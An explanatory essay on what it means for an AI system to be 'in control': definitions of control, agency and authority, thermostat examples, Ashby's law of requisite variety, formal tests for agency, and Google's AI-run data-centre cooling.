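# What It Means for an AI System to Be in Control, and How Narrow Optimisers Differ from General Agents

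## What control, optimisation, agency and authority mean

Computer programs now make many decisions that people used to make, such as when a data centre's cooling pump runs, who gets a bank loan, how posts are ranked and which shares are bought or sold. People disagree about whether any of these programs *controls* anything. An engineer will say that the pump program does, since "control system" is the ordinary name for such a thing. Someone concerned with who holds power will say that it doesn't, because the company that owns the building chose the temperature and can switch the program off. The two may agree on every fact about the pump but mean different things by "control".

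In everyday use, "control" covers at least four things: holding a quantity steady, influencing people, pursuing one's own goals, and having a right, recognised by others, to make decisions. A system can have some of these without the others. For example, a heating system can hold a room at 20°C all winter without anyone giving it the right to make decisions.

In engineering, a *controller* is a device or program that senses a variable, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers call the target the *setpoint*. A *disturbance* is anything outside the controller that pushes the variable away from the setpoint, such as an open window in a heated room in winter. *Operational control* means running a process from moment to moment towards a goal that someone else has set.

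A controller keeps a value near its setpoint, whereas an optimiser raises or lowers a measure as far as it can. A *narrow optimiser* improves one fixed measure in one domain with a fixed set of actions. An example is a program that lowers a building's electricity use by adjusting its pumps and fans. An *agent* is a system that chooses its behaviour for the effects it expects, and that would behave differently if those effects changed. It is not obvious whether a thermostat meets this definition. A *general agent* can choose its behaviour in this way for many goals, including new ones, over many steps and in many domains. Knowing which of these terms fits a system is not enough to tell who is in control.

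### Setting goals and getting them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people write at length about humanity losing control to AI without first establishing what control is. The older definitions they collect come from particular fields and do not apply well outside them. In the armed forces, control is a commander's authority over part of what other units do, together with responsibility for implementing orders. In management theory, it is the process by which managers get the people under them to carry out a strategy. In control engineering, it is the manipulation of an input to make an output behave in a desired way. This last definition suits a petrochemical plant but does not obviously suit a school teacher or a political party, though either can be in control.

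They instead define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to "reliably achieve those goals". A goal here is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, so "between 18 and 22°C in the office" counts as one goal. Travelling faster than light is not a plausibly attainable goal. Winning the lottery is attainable, but not reliably, at least without cheating. Tomorrow's sunrise is a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control it, even though people want it to happen.

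Chin and colleagues set no threshold for "plausible" or "reliable" and leave both to the context and to whoever sets the goal. This makes the terms loose, since two people who agree that a machine runs properly 95% of the time can still disagree about whether its owner is in control of it if one of them requires 99%. But a single threshold for both nuclear plants and classrooms would probably be worse.

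The definition does not mention control *over* another thing. Influence over one's surroundings helps but is not enough. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a farmer who cares about eating has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook. People could therefore lose control because of AI without any AI gaining it.

Chin and colleagues call whatever sets a goal the *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to reach it the *system*. In an office with a thermostat and a heater, the person who wants 20°C is the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system. The thermostat never sets a goal of its own. An entity can also be part of its own system. When the United States decided to put a man on the Moon, its government set the goal and was part of the system that reached it, in a programme that needed up to 400,000 workers. An entity can also be part of another entity's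 system. A delivery company uses trucks and drivers to meet its goals about parcels, and each driver is also an entity, with goals about the route, the schedule and life outside work.

Chin and colleagues class AI with a low level of autonomy as a system. More autonomous AI, which developers call agentic, may be both a system and an entity, and they do not require it to be conscious to count as an entity. A corporation can "want" higher returns in a functional sense without having an inner life, and an AI that shows enough goal-directed behaviour can want things in the same sense.

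Chin and colleagues also let an observer infer a goal from behaviour, which makes it harder to explain why a thermostat is not an entity. They credit mathematics with the goal of discovering truths because of how mathematicians behave, although nobody set the field that goal. A thermostat also behaves as if it had a goal. It seems to be excluded because it cannot choose to lower its target from 20°C to 17°C when fuel becomes expensive; somebody has to turn the dial. When judging whether an AI agent is an entity, it would therefore be more useful to look at whether it replaces its goals than at how persistently it pursues one.

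On this account, an entity needs four things to be in control. One is the ability to set goals and keep resetting them, since circumstances change and some goals fail. For example, a job applicant who gets no offers may apply elsewhere or eventually settle for early retirement.

To be in control, a system must have a working *control loop*. It senses, decides and intervenes, repeating these steps for as long as it has the goal, and each round of sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. The parts of the system don't have to be machines, and a round can be slow. For example, a company's managers may collect data for years before they make one decision to expand into a new country.

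The system also needs *requisite variety*, cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to counter the environment's disturbances. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes a reading once a year. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). Effective variety is the one that counts, because even a powerful heater can let the room get cold in a blizzard if its owner caps it to save fuel.

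Where a system has parts with goals of their own, those goals must also align well enough with the larger goal. Two goals align if pursuing one contributes to the other, and they are misaligned if pursuing one jeopardises the other. Many goals are irrelevant to each other. A delivery driver who learns the guitar after work doesn't affect the company's goals, but one who steals the truck does. Misalignment can also be subtler. If the company pays a bonus for delivered parcels, and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver has scanned it at the right address, a driver can scan the parcels at the door and keep them. Alignment also tends to reduce variety. Drivers with more discretion can cope better with a closed road, but they also have more ways of working against the company.

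Chin and colleagues define control separately for each goal, using a function *f*(*g*, *s*) of a goal *g* and a system *s*. The function returns yes when the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it. An entity is in control of *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for some system *s* available to it. It is in control without qualification if the function returns yes for every pair of goal and system that it actually picks. Control of a goal does not imply control of its sub-goals, or vice versa. For example, a shepherd with a good dog can move the flock wherever he likes but has no direct control over any particular sheep.

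### What "wants" adds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a different kind of definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. By his definition, A controls B if and only if A can "drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states" A wants (2015 edition, quoted in Gentry's *Extended Control Systems*, 2020). To the extent that A can't get B into a state A wants, A does not control B, so control comes in degrees here as well. A driver can control a car without being able to make it fly, because flying is not one of a car's normal states, but loses much of that control if the steering jams to the left.

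Dennett's definition needs the verb "wants", because without it every strong cause would count as a controller. The Moon moves the sea up and down through its normal range of states, but nobody would say that it controls the sea, because the Moon doesn't want the sea to be at any particular level. Dennett did not restrict the word to human desires, though, and Gentry suggests reading it as a goal-state: A has the goal that B move into a certain state. On this reading, a camera's autofocus unit controls the lens, since it has the goal of a sharp image and can move the lens until it gets one. The photographer in turn controls the autofocus unit by switching it on. *Control* (TsviBT, 2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical writing about AI safety), uses the term *goal delegation* for controlling an outcome by making it the target of something else's control. Turning a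 thermostat's dial is about the simplest case.

Control requires both a goal and some way of following up on it. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) compared remote control with ballistic trajectories to show that causing something is different from controlling it. A gunner causes a shell's flight but cannot correct for a gust of wind once the shell has left the barrel. A drone pilot can make that correction, and Dennett points out that all such control depends on feedback loops.

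To rule out luck as well, Gentry adapts an account by another philosopher, Josh Shepherd. On this account, an agent exercises control to the degree that its behaviour matches its goal, provided that two conditions hold. The match must fall within the range the agent normally achieves across a large and well-chosen set of other circumstances, and it must come about by the causal route that normally produces the agent's successes. Someone who hits the bullseye once with both eyes shut matches the goal perfectly but meets neither condition.

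Under Dennett's definition, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the person who set the thermostat is in control, and the thermostat is not. Both can be true, because "A controls B" describes a relation between two things, while "being in control" describes somebody with goals. The pump program can control the pump (operational control) while the company stays in control of the cooling. The loan program is harder to classify. It sorts applicants, which the bank hopes will reduce defaults, but it is not obvious what the program holds steady.

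### The right to decide

People also say that a judge or a minister is "in control" of a decision, meaning that they have authority over it, which no sensor could detect. *Authority* is the recognised right to decide, together with responsibility for the decision.

In *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, on whatever basis. He defined *Herrschaft*, his word for rule, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. English translations of *Herrschaft* vary between "imperative control" and "imperative co-ordination", so the confusion of control with authority is not new. In the chapter *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*, Weber adds that the term excludes some ways of exercising power or influence over people.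 An advertiser may change what millions of people buy without issuing a command.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished authorities that are merely effective, or *de facto*, from legitimate ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, a state is a *de facto* authority if it claims the right to rule and enough people go along with the claim, whereas a legitimate authority actually has that right. Raz also held, according to the encyclopedia's *Authority* (2004), that an order gives its recipient a *pre-emptive reason*. This combines a reason to do the thing because of who ordered it, whatever the order's content, with a reason not to act on certain considerations that would otherwise count. For example, an employee cannot refuse an assigned task on the ground that another would be more efficient, but may be able to refuse because it is dangerous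 or immoral, if those considerations lie outside the scope of the manager's authority.

The word "recognised" makes the definition of authority closer to Weber's than to Raz's, because it concerns whether people and institutions treat somebody as entitled to decide, not whether they should. A legislature could give a machine recognised authority that, by Raz's standard, the machine has no right to.

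On a highway, authority and operational control belong to different parties. Gentry imagines a driver called Caroline on a long, empty road with a speed limit of 65 mph, who knows that the police patrol it and switches on her cruise control. The legislature has the authority to set the limit, while the cruise control, which has no authority, holds her car's speed. If the legislature lowers the limit to 55 mph while she is on the road, her duty changes at once, but the cruise control goes on holding 65 as well as before. If the police then stop the car, they fine Caroline.

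A program's output can also become more like an order than advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to believe something (such as a doctor's diagnosis), from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. By itself, a credit score is a reason to believe something about a borrower. If a bank requires its loan officers to follow the score, the score works as a directive, and its authority comes from the bank.

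### Can anyone control a society?

All of this assumes that somebody can steer people and institutions, which some social theorists deny. Chin and colleagues take as their example a 2025 work by Watson and Brezovec, who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Watson and Brezovec see a political system or a public debate as *autopoietic*, meaning that it continually reproduces itself by its own internal logic. It does not turn inputs into outputs as a machine does, so outsiders can only perturb it, not instruct it. They call control a fantasy and instead recommend "attunement", which means learning how the system operates and then intervening in ways that are viable within its own logic.

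Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they mean by control. A delivery company that offers its drivers a bonus and leaves the driving to them still gets its parcels delivered, by shaping conditions instead of dictating. They attribute the disagreement largely to framing, since Watson and Brezovec stress how little an outsider can do, while Chin and colleagues stress what an outsider can still do. They also make the practical argument that without the concept of control, we couldn't distinguish a situation that somebody can steer from one that nobody can.

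The reply rebuts the claim that control of social systems is impossible in principle, but it does not show that any particular attempt succeeds. If a ministry can stir up public opinion but cannot predict which way opinion will move, then "perturb" is the accurate verb. The ministry is not in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because it does not reliably get what it set out to get. Determining whether somebody controls a given institution therefore requires evidence about that institution.

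Something has *influence* but not control if it can change what happens but can't reliably bring about a chosen outcome. TsviBT, who admits to having no satisfactory definition of control, illustrates the difference with a thermostat set to 90°F (32°C) and a window air conditioner running in the same room. The air conditioner can't stop the room from getting hot, but it makes the furnace work noticeably harder.

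### Four questions to ask of a system

Caroline's car will do for trying the questions out.

Caroline sets the goal when she presses the button at 65 mph. When a program has more freedom to act, it helps to find out who can drop the goal and choose another.

A system controls particular outcomes against particular disturbances. Simple cruise control, for example, keeps a car's speed steady despite hills and headwinds, but it does not keep the car in its lane or away from the truck in front. People can easily credit a system with control of a whole activity when it controls only one variable in it.

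*Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?* Suppose a mechanic rewired the throttle so that opening it slowed the car. Caroline would notice within seconds and do something else. A simple cruise control would keep opening the throttle as the car lost speed.

*Who may override it, and can they in practice?* An override is a person's practical ability to stop, reverse or replace what a system does. Caroline is allowed to brake, and the cruise control disengages when she does. An official may have the formal right to overrule a program but little practical ability to do so, with several hundred of its decisions to check in a morning and no information except the program's own score.

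## The thermostat: when does a controller count as an agent?

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that engineers call a controller, and people who agree about how it works have long disagreed about whether it is also an agent. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook counts even simple feedback systems as agents. The paper also cites the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, who held that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent but isn't one.

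### The feedback loop and its limits

Suppose a room has an electric heater that is either on or off, and somebody has set the thermostat to 20°C. When the thermostat's sensor reads 19.5°C, a switch closes and the heater warms the room. At 20.5°C the switch opens, and the room cools until the reading is back at 19.5°C. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the heater from clicking on and off every few seconds. Each action changes the next reading, which engineers call feedback. This is *negative* feedback because the action works against the deviation from 20°C.

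A thermostat registers only the temperature, so it responds the same way whether an open window or a frosty night has cooled the room. Its designers therefore don't have to foresee every disturbance, as long as each one affects the air temperature and the heater is strong enough to make up for it.

How strong that is depends on the room. Suppose the room loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside, and the heater supplies 5 kW. The temperature settles when the heat loss equals the supply, so a heater that runs continuously can keep the room at most 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 degrees warmer than the outside.

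| Outside | Heat needed to hold 20°C | Heater runs | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 2 kW | 40% of the time | 20°C |
| 0°C | 4 kW | 80% of the time | 20°C |
| −5°C | 5 kW | all the time | 20°C |
| −10°C | 6 kW | all the time | 15°C |
| −15°C | 7 kW | all the time | 10°C |

At −15°C the thermostat isn't faulty. It measures correctly and calls for heat, but there is no more heat to be had.

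Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, turned this kind of limit into a theorem, the *law of requisite variety*. He described regulation as a game played on a table. A disturbance D picks a row, the regulator R sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that if R always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Then with *r* rows and *c* columns, R cannot bring the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. The proof is short. To get the same outcome again in the next row, R has to move to a new column, because the old column contains that outcome only once. After *c* rows there are no new columns left, and another outcome has to come in. With variety measured in logarithms, the law becomes

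V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

The room fits the table if its heater has six settings, from 0 to 5 kW, and each extra kilowatt makes the room five degrees warmer. Six outside temperatures (20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and −5°C) each have a setting that gives 20°C indoors. Adding −10 and −15°C makes eight disturbances against six responses, and 8/6 is more than one, so there must be at least two outcomes. A thermostat that gets as close to 20°C as it can will produce three outcomes (20, 15 and 10°C). Ashby's bound gives the minimum number of outcomes but doesn't measure how unpleasant they are.

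Ashby pointed out that the law doesn't depend on experiment. It concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, so no new device can overturn it. When it is −15°C outside, a cleverer thermostat therefore won't help the cold room, but a bigger heater or better insulation will. If insulation halves the heat loss, the same 5 kW can keep the room at 20°C even when it is −30°C outside.

According to Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (a reference page by Heylighen and Joslyn), a controller does not, in general, need at least as much variety as its disturbances. People often quote the law in a stronger form that requires this, but that form ignores buffering, the variety that disappears without any action by the regulator. For example, thick walls can absorb an hour of frost before the thermostat registers it. The page's own example is a bacterium that has only two actions,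 increasing or decreasing its random movement, and still finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment.

A regulator is also limited by the information it receives. Ashby argued that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives at most 576,000 bits a day, and complete regulation would take ten million, so he cannot achieve it however skilled he is. Similarly, a thermostat in the hall can't correct for a cold bedroom behind a closed door, because it doesn't measure the temperature there.

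### Selection and control

A thermostat keeps a room within a small set of its possible states, which makes it an optimiser on some definitions. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) starts from a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to measure optimisation by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. Demski argues that this measure groups together two different kinds of process.

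In *selection*, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. Only the final choice matters. For example, an engineer might simulate a winter with 200 different pairs of switching temperatures, then build a thermostat with the pair that kept the house most comfortable. Testing the other 199 takes some computing time but doesn't make any real house cold. In *control*, there is one path and every action on it matters. Demski's standard example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly a second route if it misses. A thermostat on the wall also can't rerun the winter, so it can't undo the damage if it lets the pipes freeze.

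The difference matters when measuring how well a process performs. The engineer can compare the chosen pair with a random one from the 200. For the thermostat, somebody first has to decide whether the heater would otherwise have stayed off, stayed on, or switched at random.

Demski orders examples by how agent-like they seem. A bottlecap does its job well but has no real sensors or actuators. A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a target. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, but no single part of it represents the target. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. A guided missile tracks its target and probably calculates its course from a formula, though Demski is unsure how real missiles work. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves.

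Some researchers reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally. It seems sensible that this definition includes the chess program and excludes the bottlecap, but it also excludes the plant. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, but doesn't say exactly where.

Chess also shows why powerful controllers often contain a search. A thermostat can work by a fixed rule because it has only two actions and its readings fall into a few classes. Nobody could write out a good reply to every chess position, and the value of a move depends on what comes after it. But a program can try moves on an internal board, where a blunder does no harm, and then play the one that came out best. The search gives the controller some of the advantages of selection, to the extent that its internal picture of the game is accurate.

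Searches also produce controllers. The engineer's 200 simulations produced the thermostat, which doesn't run a selection process itself. Natural selection produced plants, and researchers train robot-steering networks in physics simulators because a simulated crash doesn't damage a robot.

Demski is not satisfied with any definition of the difference between selection and control. Selection usually has better feedback than control, but a thermostat with perfect readings is still a controller. In control, earlier choices often affect later ones. They don't when a gambler chooses among slot machines with fixed, unknown odds, but Demski still calls this control because the gambler keeps every win and loss. The best attempt is that selection is judged by the end result and control by each result along the way. Evolution doesn't fit this definition, because it is plainly selection even though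 organisms live and die throughout. Demski ends up suggesting that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. The thermostat is an easy case on either reading, because it contains no search.

### Wiring the heater backwards

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system has observed. This definition doesn't require the system to perform a search. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

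"Discovering Agents" uses the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, 0.30. If the experimenter reduces the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change heads left. The mouse should also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually lands on the opposite side. These changes in behaviour are the evidence that the mouse is an agent.

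A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what helps it get it. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it stands. If the mouse cares only about cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

For the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues change the heater so that it cools the room. In the example above, it is 5°C outside, and the machine now removes 5 kW when it is on. When the reading falls to 19.5°C, the switch closes. The room gets colder, so the switch stays closed, and in theory the temperature heads for −20°C. With the machine unplugged, it would have stopped at 5°C. The readings fall for hours, but nothing in the thermostat uses them to revise its rule, so by the definition it is not an agent.

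If the thermostat's designers had known that the machine cooled the room, they would have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They apply the same reasoning to software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy generally isn't, because nothing changes it once training has stopped.

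This works only if the designers know about the change. If someone swaps the wires after the sale and tells nobody, the designers won't adapt either, but that doesn't count against them as agents. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy from changes made afterwards, and the agent can respond only to the earlier ones.

They admit that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This seems right about the thermostat, but a bottlecap together with its manufacturer also passes the test, because the manufacturer would have made wider caps if bottles had wider necks. Passing the test with the maker included shows that somebody's purpose shaped the object. To find out whether the object itself does any of the adapting, we have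 to test it separately.

Kenton and colleagues describe other limits of the procedure. They prove that it labels everything correctly only under five assumptions. One is that agents make the best possible choice in every situation, which no heating engineer does. If two agents share one goal, like a person and a robot helper, the procedure reports a single agent. The result also depends on which variables the investigator puts into the model. For example, the investigator finds an agent in the heating system only if the model includes the designers.

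An improved thermostat could pass the test without its designers' help. Every Monday it would run the heater for ten minutes, check whether the temperature went up or down, and reverse its rule if necessary. If someone rewired the heater so that the thermostat's signals had the opposite effect, the room would be back at 20°C within a week. This *self-checking thermostat* resembles the mouse in one respect, since it adapts when the effects of its actions change, but it still aims at 20°C because somebody turned the dial to 20.

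In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the definition of Kenton and colleagues and require three abilities of an agent: to produce actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. They credit an ordinary thermostat with only the first. An advanced robotic gripper has all three, since it can adjust its grasp when one of its parts becomes less responsive. But they stress that these abilities amount to autonomy in *means*, which is weaker than autonomy in *ends*, the ability to generate one's own goals.

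### Which description fits better?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) approaches the question from the observer's side. It uses Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The *physical stance* treats the thing as a mechanism. The physical stance suits a falling stone, because saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola.

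Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into competing hypotheses. A *device* description says directly which output follows which input. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts whatever actions serve it. Each description gives some probability to the behaviour that the observer has seen. If the observer starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> ÷ (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>),

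where each *M* is the probability that the description, averaged over all its versions, gives to the behaviour.

In an invented example, an observer has noted ten moments when the room was below 20°C, and the thermostat called for heat every time. The device description is "if the temperature is below the setting, heat", and the agent description is "keep the temperature close to the setting". If each has a 5% chance of being wrong at any one moment, both give the record a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so P(agent) = 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.5. A thousand more such moments would leave it at 0.5. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, say the thermostat is on a knife edge because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

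Suppose the heater is rewired so that it cools the room, and the thermostat still calls for heat at 18°C and again at 17°C. Under the device description, each call had probability 0.95. An agent that knew about the rewiring would have called for heat only by mistake, with probability 0.05 each time. The odds are now 361 to 1 in favour of the device, and P(agent) drops to about 0.003. This agrees with the result of Kenton and colleagues, but it depends on the assumption that the agent knew about the rewiring. An agent that wrongly believed the heater still worked would also have called for heat.

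Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled the triangle both as a device, which reacts to its last move and whatever is in front of it, and as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

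| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (probability 0.92) |

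For the straight run to the balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The long detour still counts as an agent's behaviour because the balloon was hard to reach, and a set of reactions alone would have been unlikely to reach it.

In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to a different one. An agent description that allowed for changes of goal scored 30.30, beating the device description's 64.49 (lower is better). An agent description that did not allow for them scored 92.14 and lost. The triangle's path was the same in both cases, so the verdict depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered.

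This method and the causal test can also give different results. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without looking ahead. Described as a device, the network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. "It wants to win at Go" is a much better description because it is short and predicts a lot. But a trained network that no longer learns would generally fail the test of Kenton and colleagues, because it would keep making the same moves if somebody changed the rules.

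Kenton and colleagues criticise the Bayesian approach on two grounds. If a system has very few possible behaviours, describing it in terms of a goal can't make the description any shorter, and the thermostat, which only switches on and off, is close to this case. The approach also relies only on what a system actually does, so someone using it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. These are good reasons to prefer an experiment where one is possible, but someone who can only watch a system has to compare descriptions.

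### As-if agency

McGregor, timorl and Virgo doubt that any test of behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems. They study *as-if agency*, working out mathematically what it means to treat a system as an agent while leaving open whether it truly is one.

They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist invents an environment for the system to believe in, which need not resemble the real one, and adds a signal for success. If the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of success in that environment, the theorist may attribute that goal and those beliefs to the system without contradiction.

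McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such interpretation. For any deterministic system (one whose responses aren't random), they also construct an environment in which no other behaviour is as good, because any deviation permanently rules out success. The theorist can therefore say that the backwards thermostat believes it must click exactly as it does or lose any chance of success, and no observation of the thermostat will contradict this. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope that something special in agents' behaviour sets them apart. In the companion paper with the proofs, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they name the work of Orseau and colleagues and say that their own results call into question whether anyone can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents in this way.

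The theorem rules out the simple test of asking whether a system's behaviour is ideal for some goal, because the answer is always yes. It is a weaker objection to comparing descriptions. Orseau and colleagues already accept that people can describe every physical system as an agent or as a device, and ask only which description makes more sense. The belief about fatal clicks is a bad description because it has to contain all the behaviour it is meant to explain. McGregor and colleagues themselves suspect that such a belief will rarely if ever be a fruitful explanation, and that their framework lacks a way to call one attribution better than another. Their objection still has some force, because calling one description better requires a standard, and that standard comes partly from the observer.

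The causal test holds up even better, because its result doesn't depend on which beliefs a theorist attributes to the two thermostats. After the rewiring, the room with the ordinary thermostat will be freezing and the room with the self-checking one will be at 20°C. That difference matters to whoever owns the heating system, even if people decline to call it agency.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) defines an agent as a system paired with an observer's interpretation of its internal states as beliefs. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of a decision made without full knowledge of the situation.) The interpretation has to be consistent, so that the beliefs change with new evidence as Bayes' rule requires and the actions are the best ones given the beliefs. The beliefs don't have to be true. Rewiring the heater therefore doesn't affect whether the thermostat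 counts as an agent, since it changes the room and not the thermostat. Biehl and Virgo note that their definition also leaves out how the system was created. A badly misinformed system can meet this definition because it requires only the coherent pursuit of a goal, whereas Kenton and colleagues require sensitivity to what actions really do.

### Does the room control the thermostat?

The cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville objected to the word "controller" itself. Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, grants that in traditional terms the thermostat controls the heating. But he points out that the room's temperature makes the thermostat switch, and the heating partly determines that temperature. He concludes that the heating system "at least partially controls the thermostat", and that which part is the controller depends on a point of view.

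Glanville is right that causes run all the way round the loop, but control, in the sense of bringing something to a target, runs only one way. If the outside stays at 5°C, the room ends up at about 20°C whether it starts at 12°C or 26°C. If someone then turns the dial to 17, the room ends up at 17°C wherever it starts. The setting therefore has a lasting effect on the room, whereas changes to the room's temperature die away. Dennett's definition of control also requires the controller to want some state, and the heater has no target temperature for the thermostat, so it doesn't control the thermostat by that definition.

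The asymmetry holds only while the heater has spare power. Below −5°C it runs all the time, so turning the dial from 20 to 22 has no effect, and each further one-degree drop outside lowers the indoor temperature by one degree. Ashby wrote that when a regulator makes the same move whatever happens, the disturbance is, "as it were, exerting full control over the outcomes".

Ashby also included the person at the dial, a controller C who sets the target and whom the regulator R must obey. (In engineering usage, the thermostat is the controller.) If R regulates perfectly and C chooses 17°C, the room will be at 17°C whatever the weather, and the same holds for any other target in range. Ashby concluded that R's perfect regulation gives C complete control. The thermostat does not set its own setpoint, and the better it regulates, the more control it gives to whoever sets it, whether that is the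 tenant or a landlord who has locked the cover. The self-checking thermostat gives that person even more control, because the room stays at the chosen temperature even after an electrician has mixed up the wires.

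## An AI that runs data-centre cooling

Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so a data centre, a building full of computers, needs a large cooling plant. Fans blow the hot air over pipes of cold water. Pumps carry the warmed water to *chillers*, which are big refrigeration machines, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Each chiller has a controller that keeps its water at a chosen temperature, called the setpoint, much as a thermostat does for a room. Choosing the setpoints is harder, because the machines affect one another. If the towers work harder, the chillers can work less, and the cheapest mix depends on the weather and on how busy the computers are.

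In most cooling plants, fixed rules called the *sequence of operations* determine the setpoints. In 2018 Google let an AI system choose them in several of its data centres. MIT Technology Review's headline, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), is accurate if "control" means operational control. Whether the AI has control in a wider sense depends on what people at the plant can still decide and do.

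### From advice to action

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google's engineers and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the system's recommendations would not break an operating limit. On a typical test day, PUE fell when the engineers switched the recommendations on and jumped back up when they switched them off.

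Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, which is the part of PUE above 1. That would take a data centre from a PUE of, say, 1.12 to about 1.10. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports the second figure as a 15% improvement in PUE as a whole. That would give the same data centre a PUE of 0.95, which is impossible because its total energy use includes the energy its computers use.

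In 2016, managers decided whether to carry out each of the AI's recommendations. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that the operators had learned some new practices from the system but found that carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work, and Google connected the system directly to the plant. In 2018, the AI's choices took effect by default, unless a person or an automatic check stopped them.

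### One round of the loop

Google's system runs its loop every five minutes. Google has published more detail about a similar algorithm. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of that algorithm, carried out with Trane, a supplier of building controls. One site was a university campus, and the other had shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

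Each round begins with a snapshot of the sensors. Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 176 available measurements. The program then generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, leaving out any that break a fixed limit on the settings themselves. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the temperatures and flows that must stay within limits. The networks have the same design but different random starting values, so the program can use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

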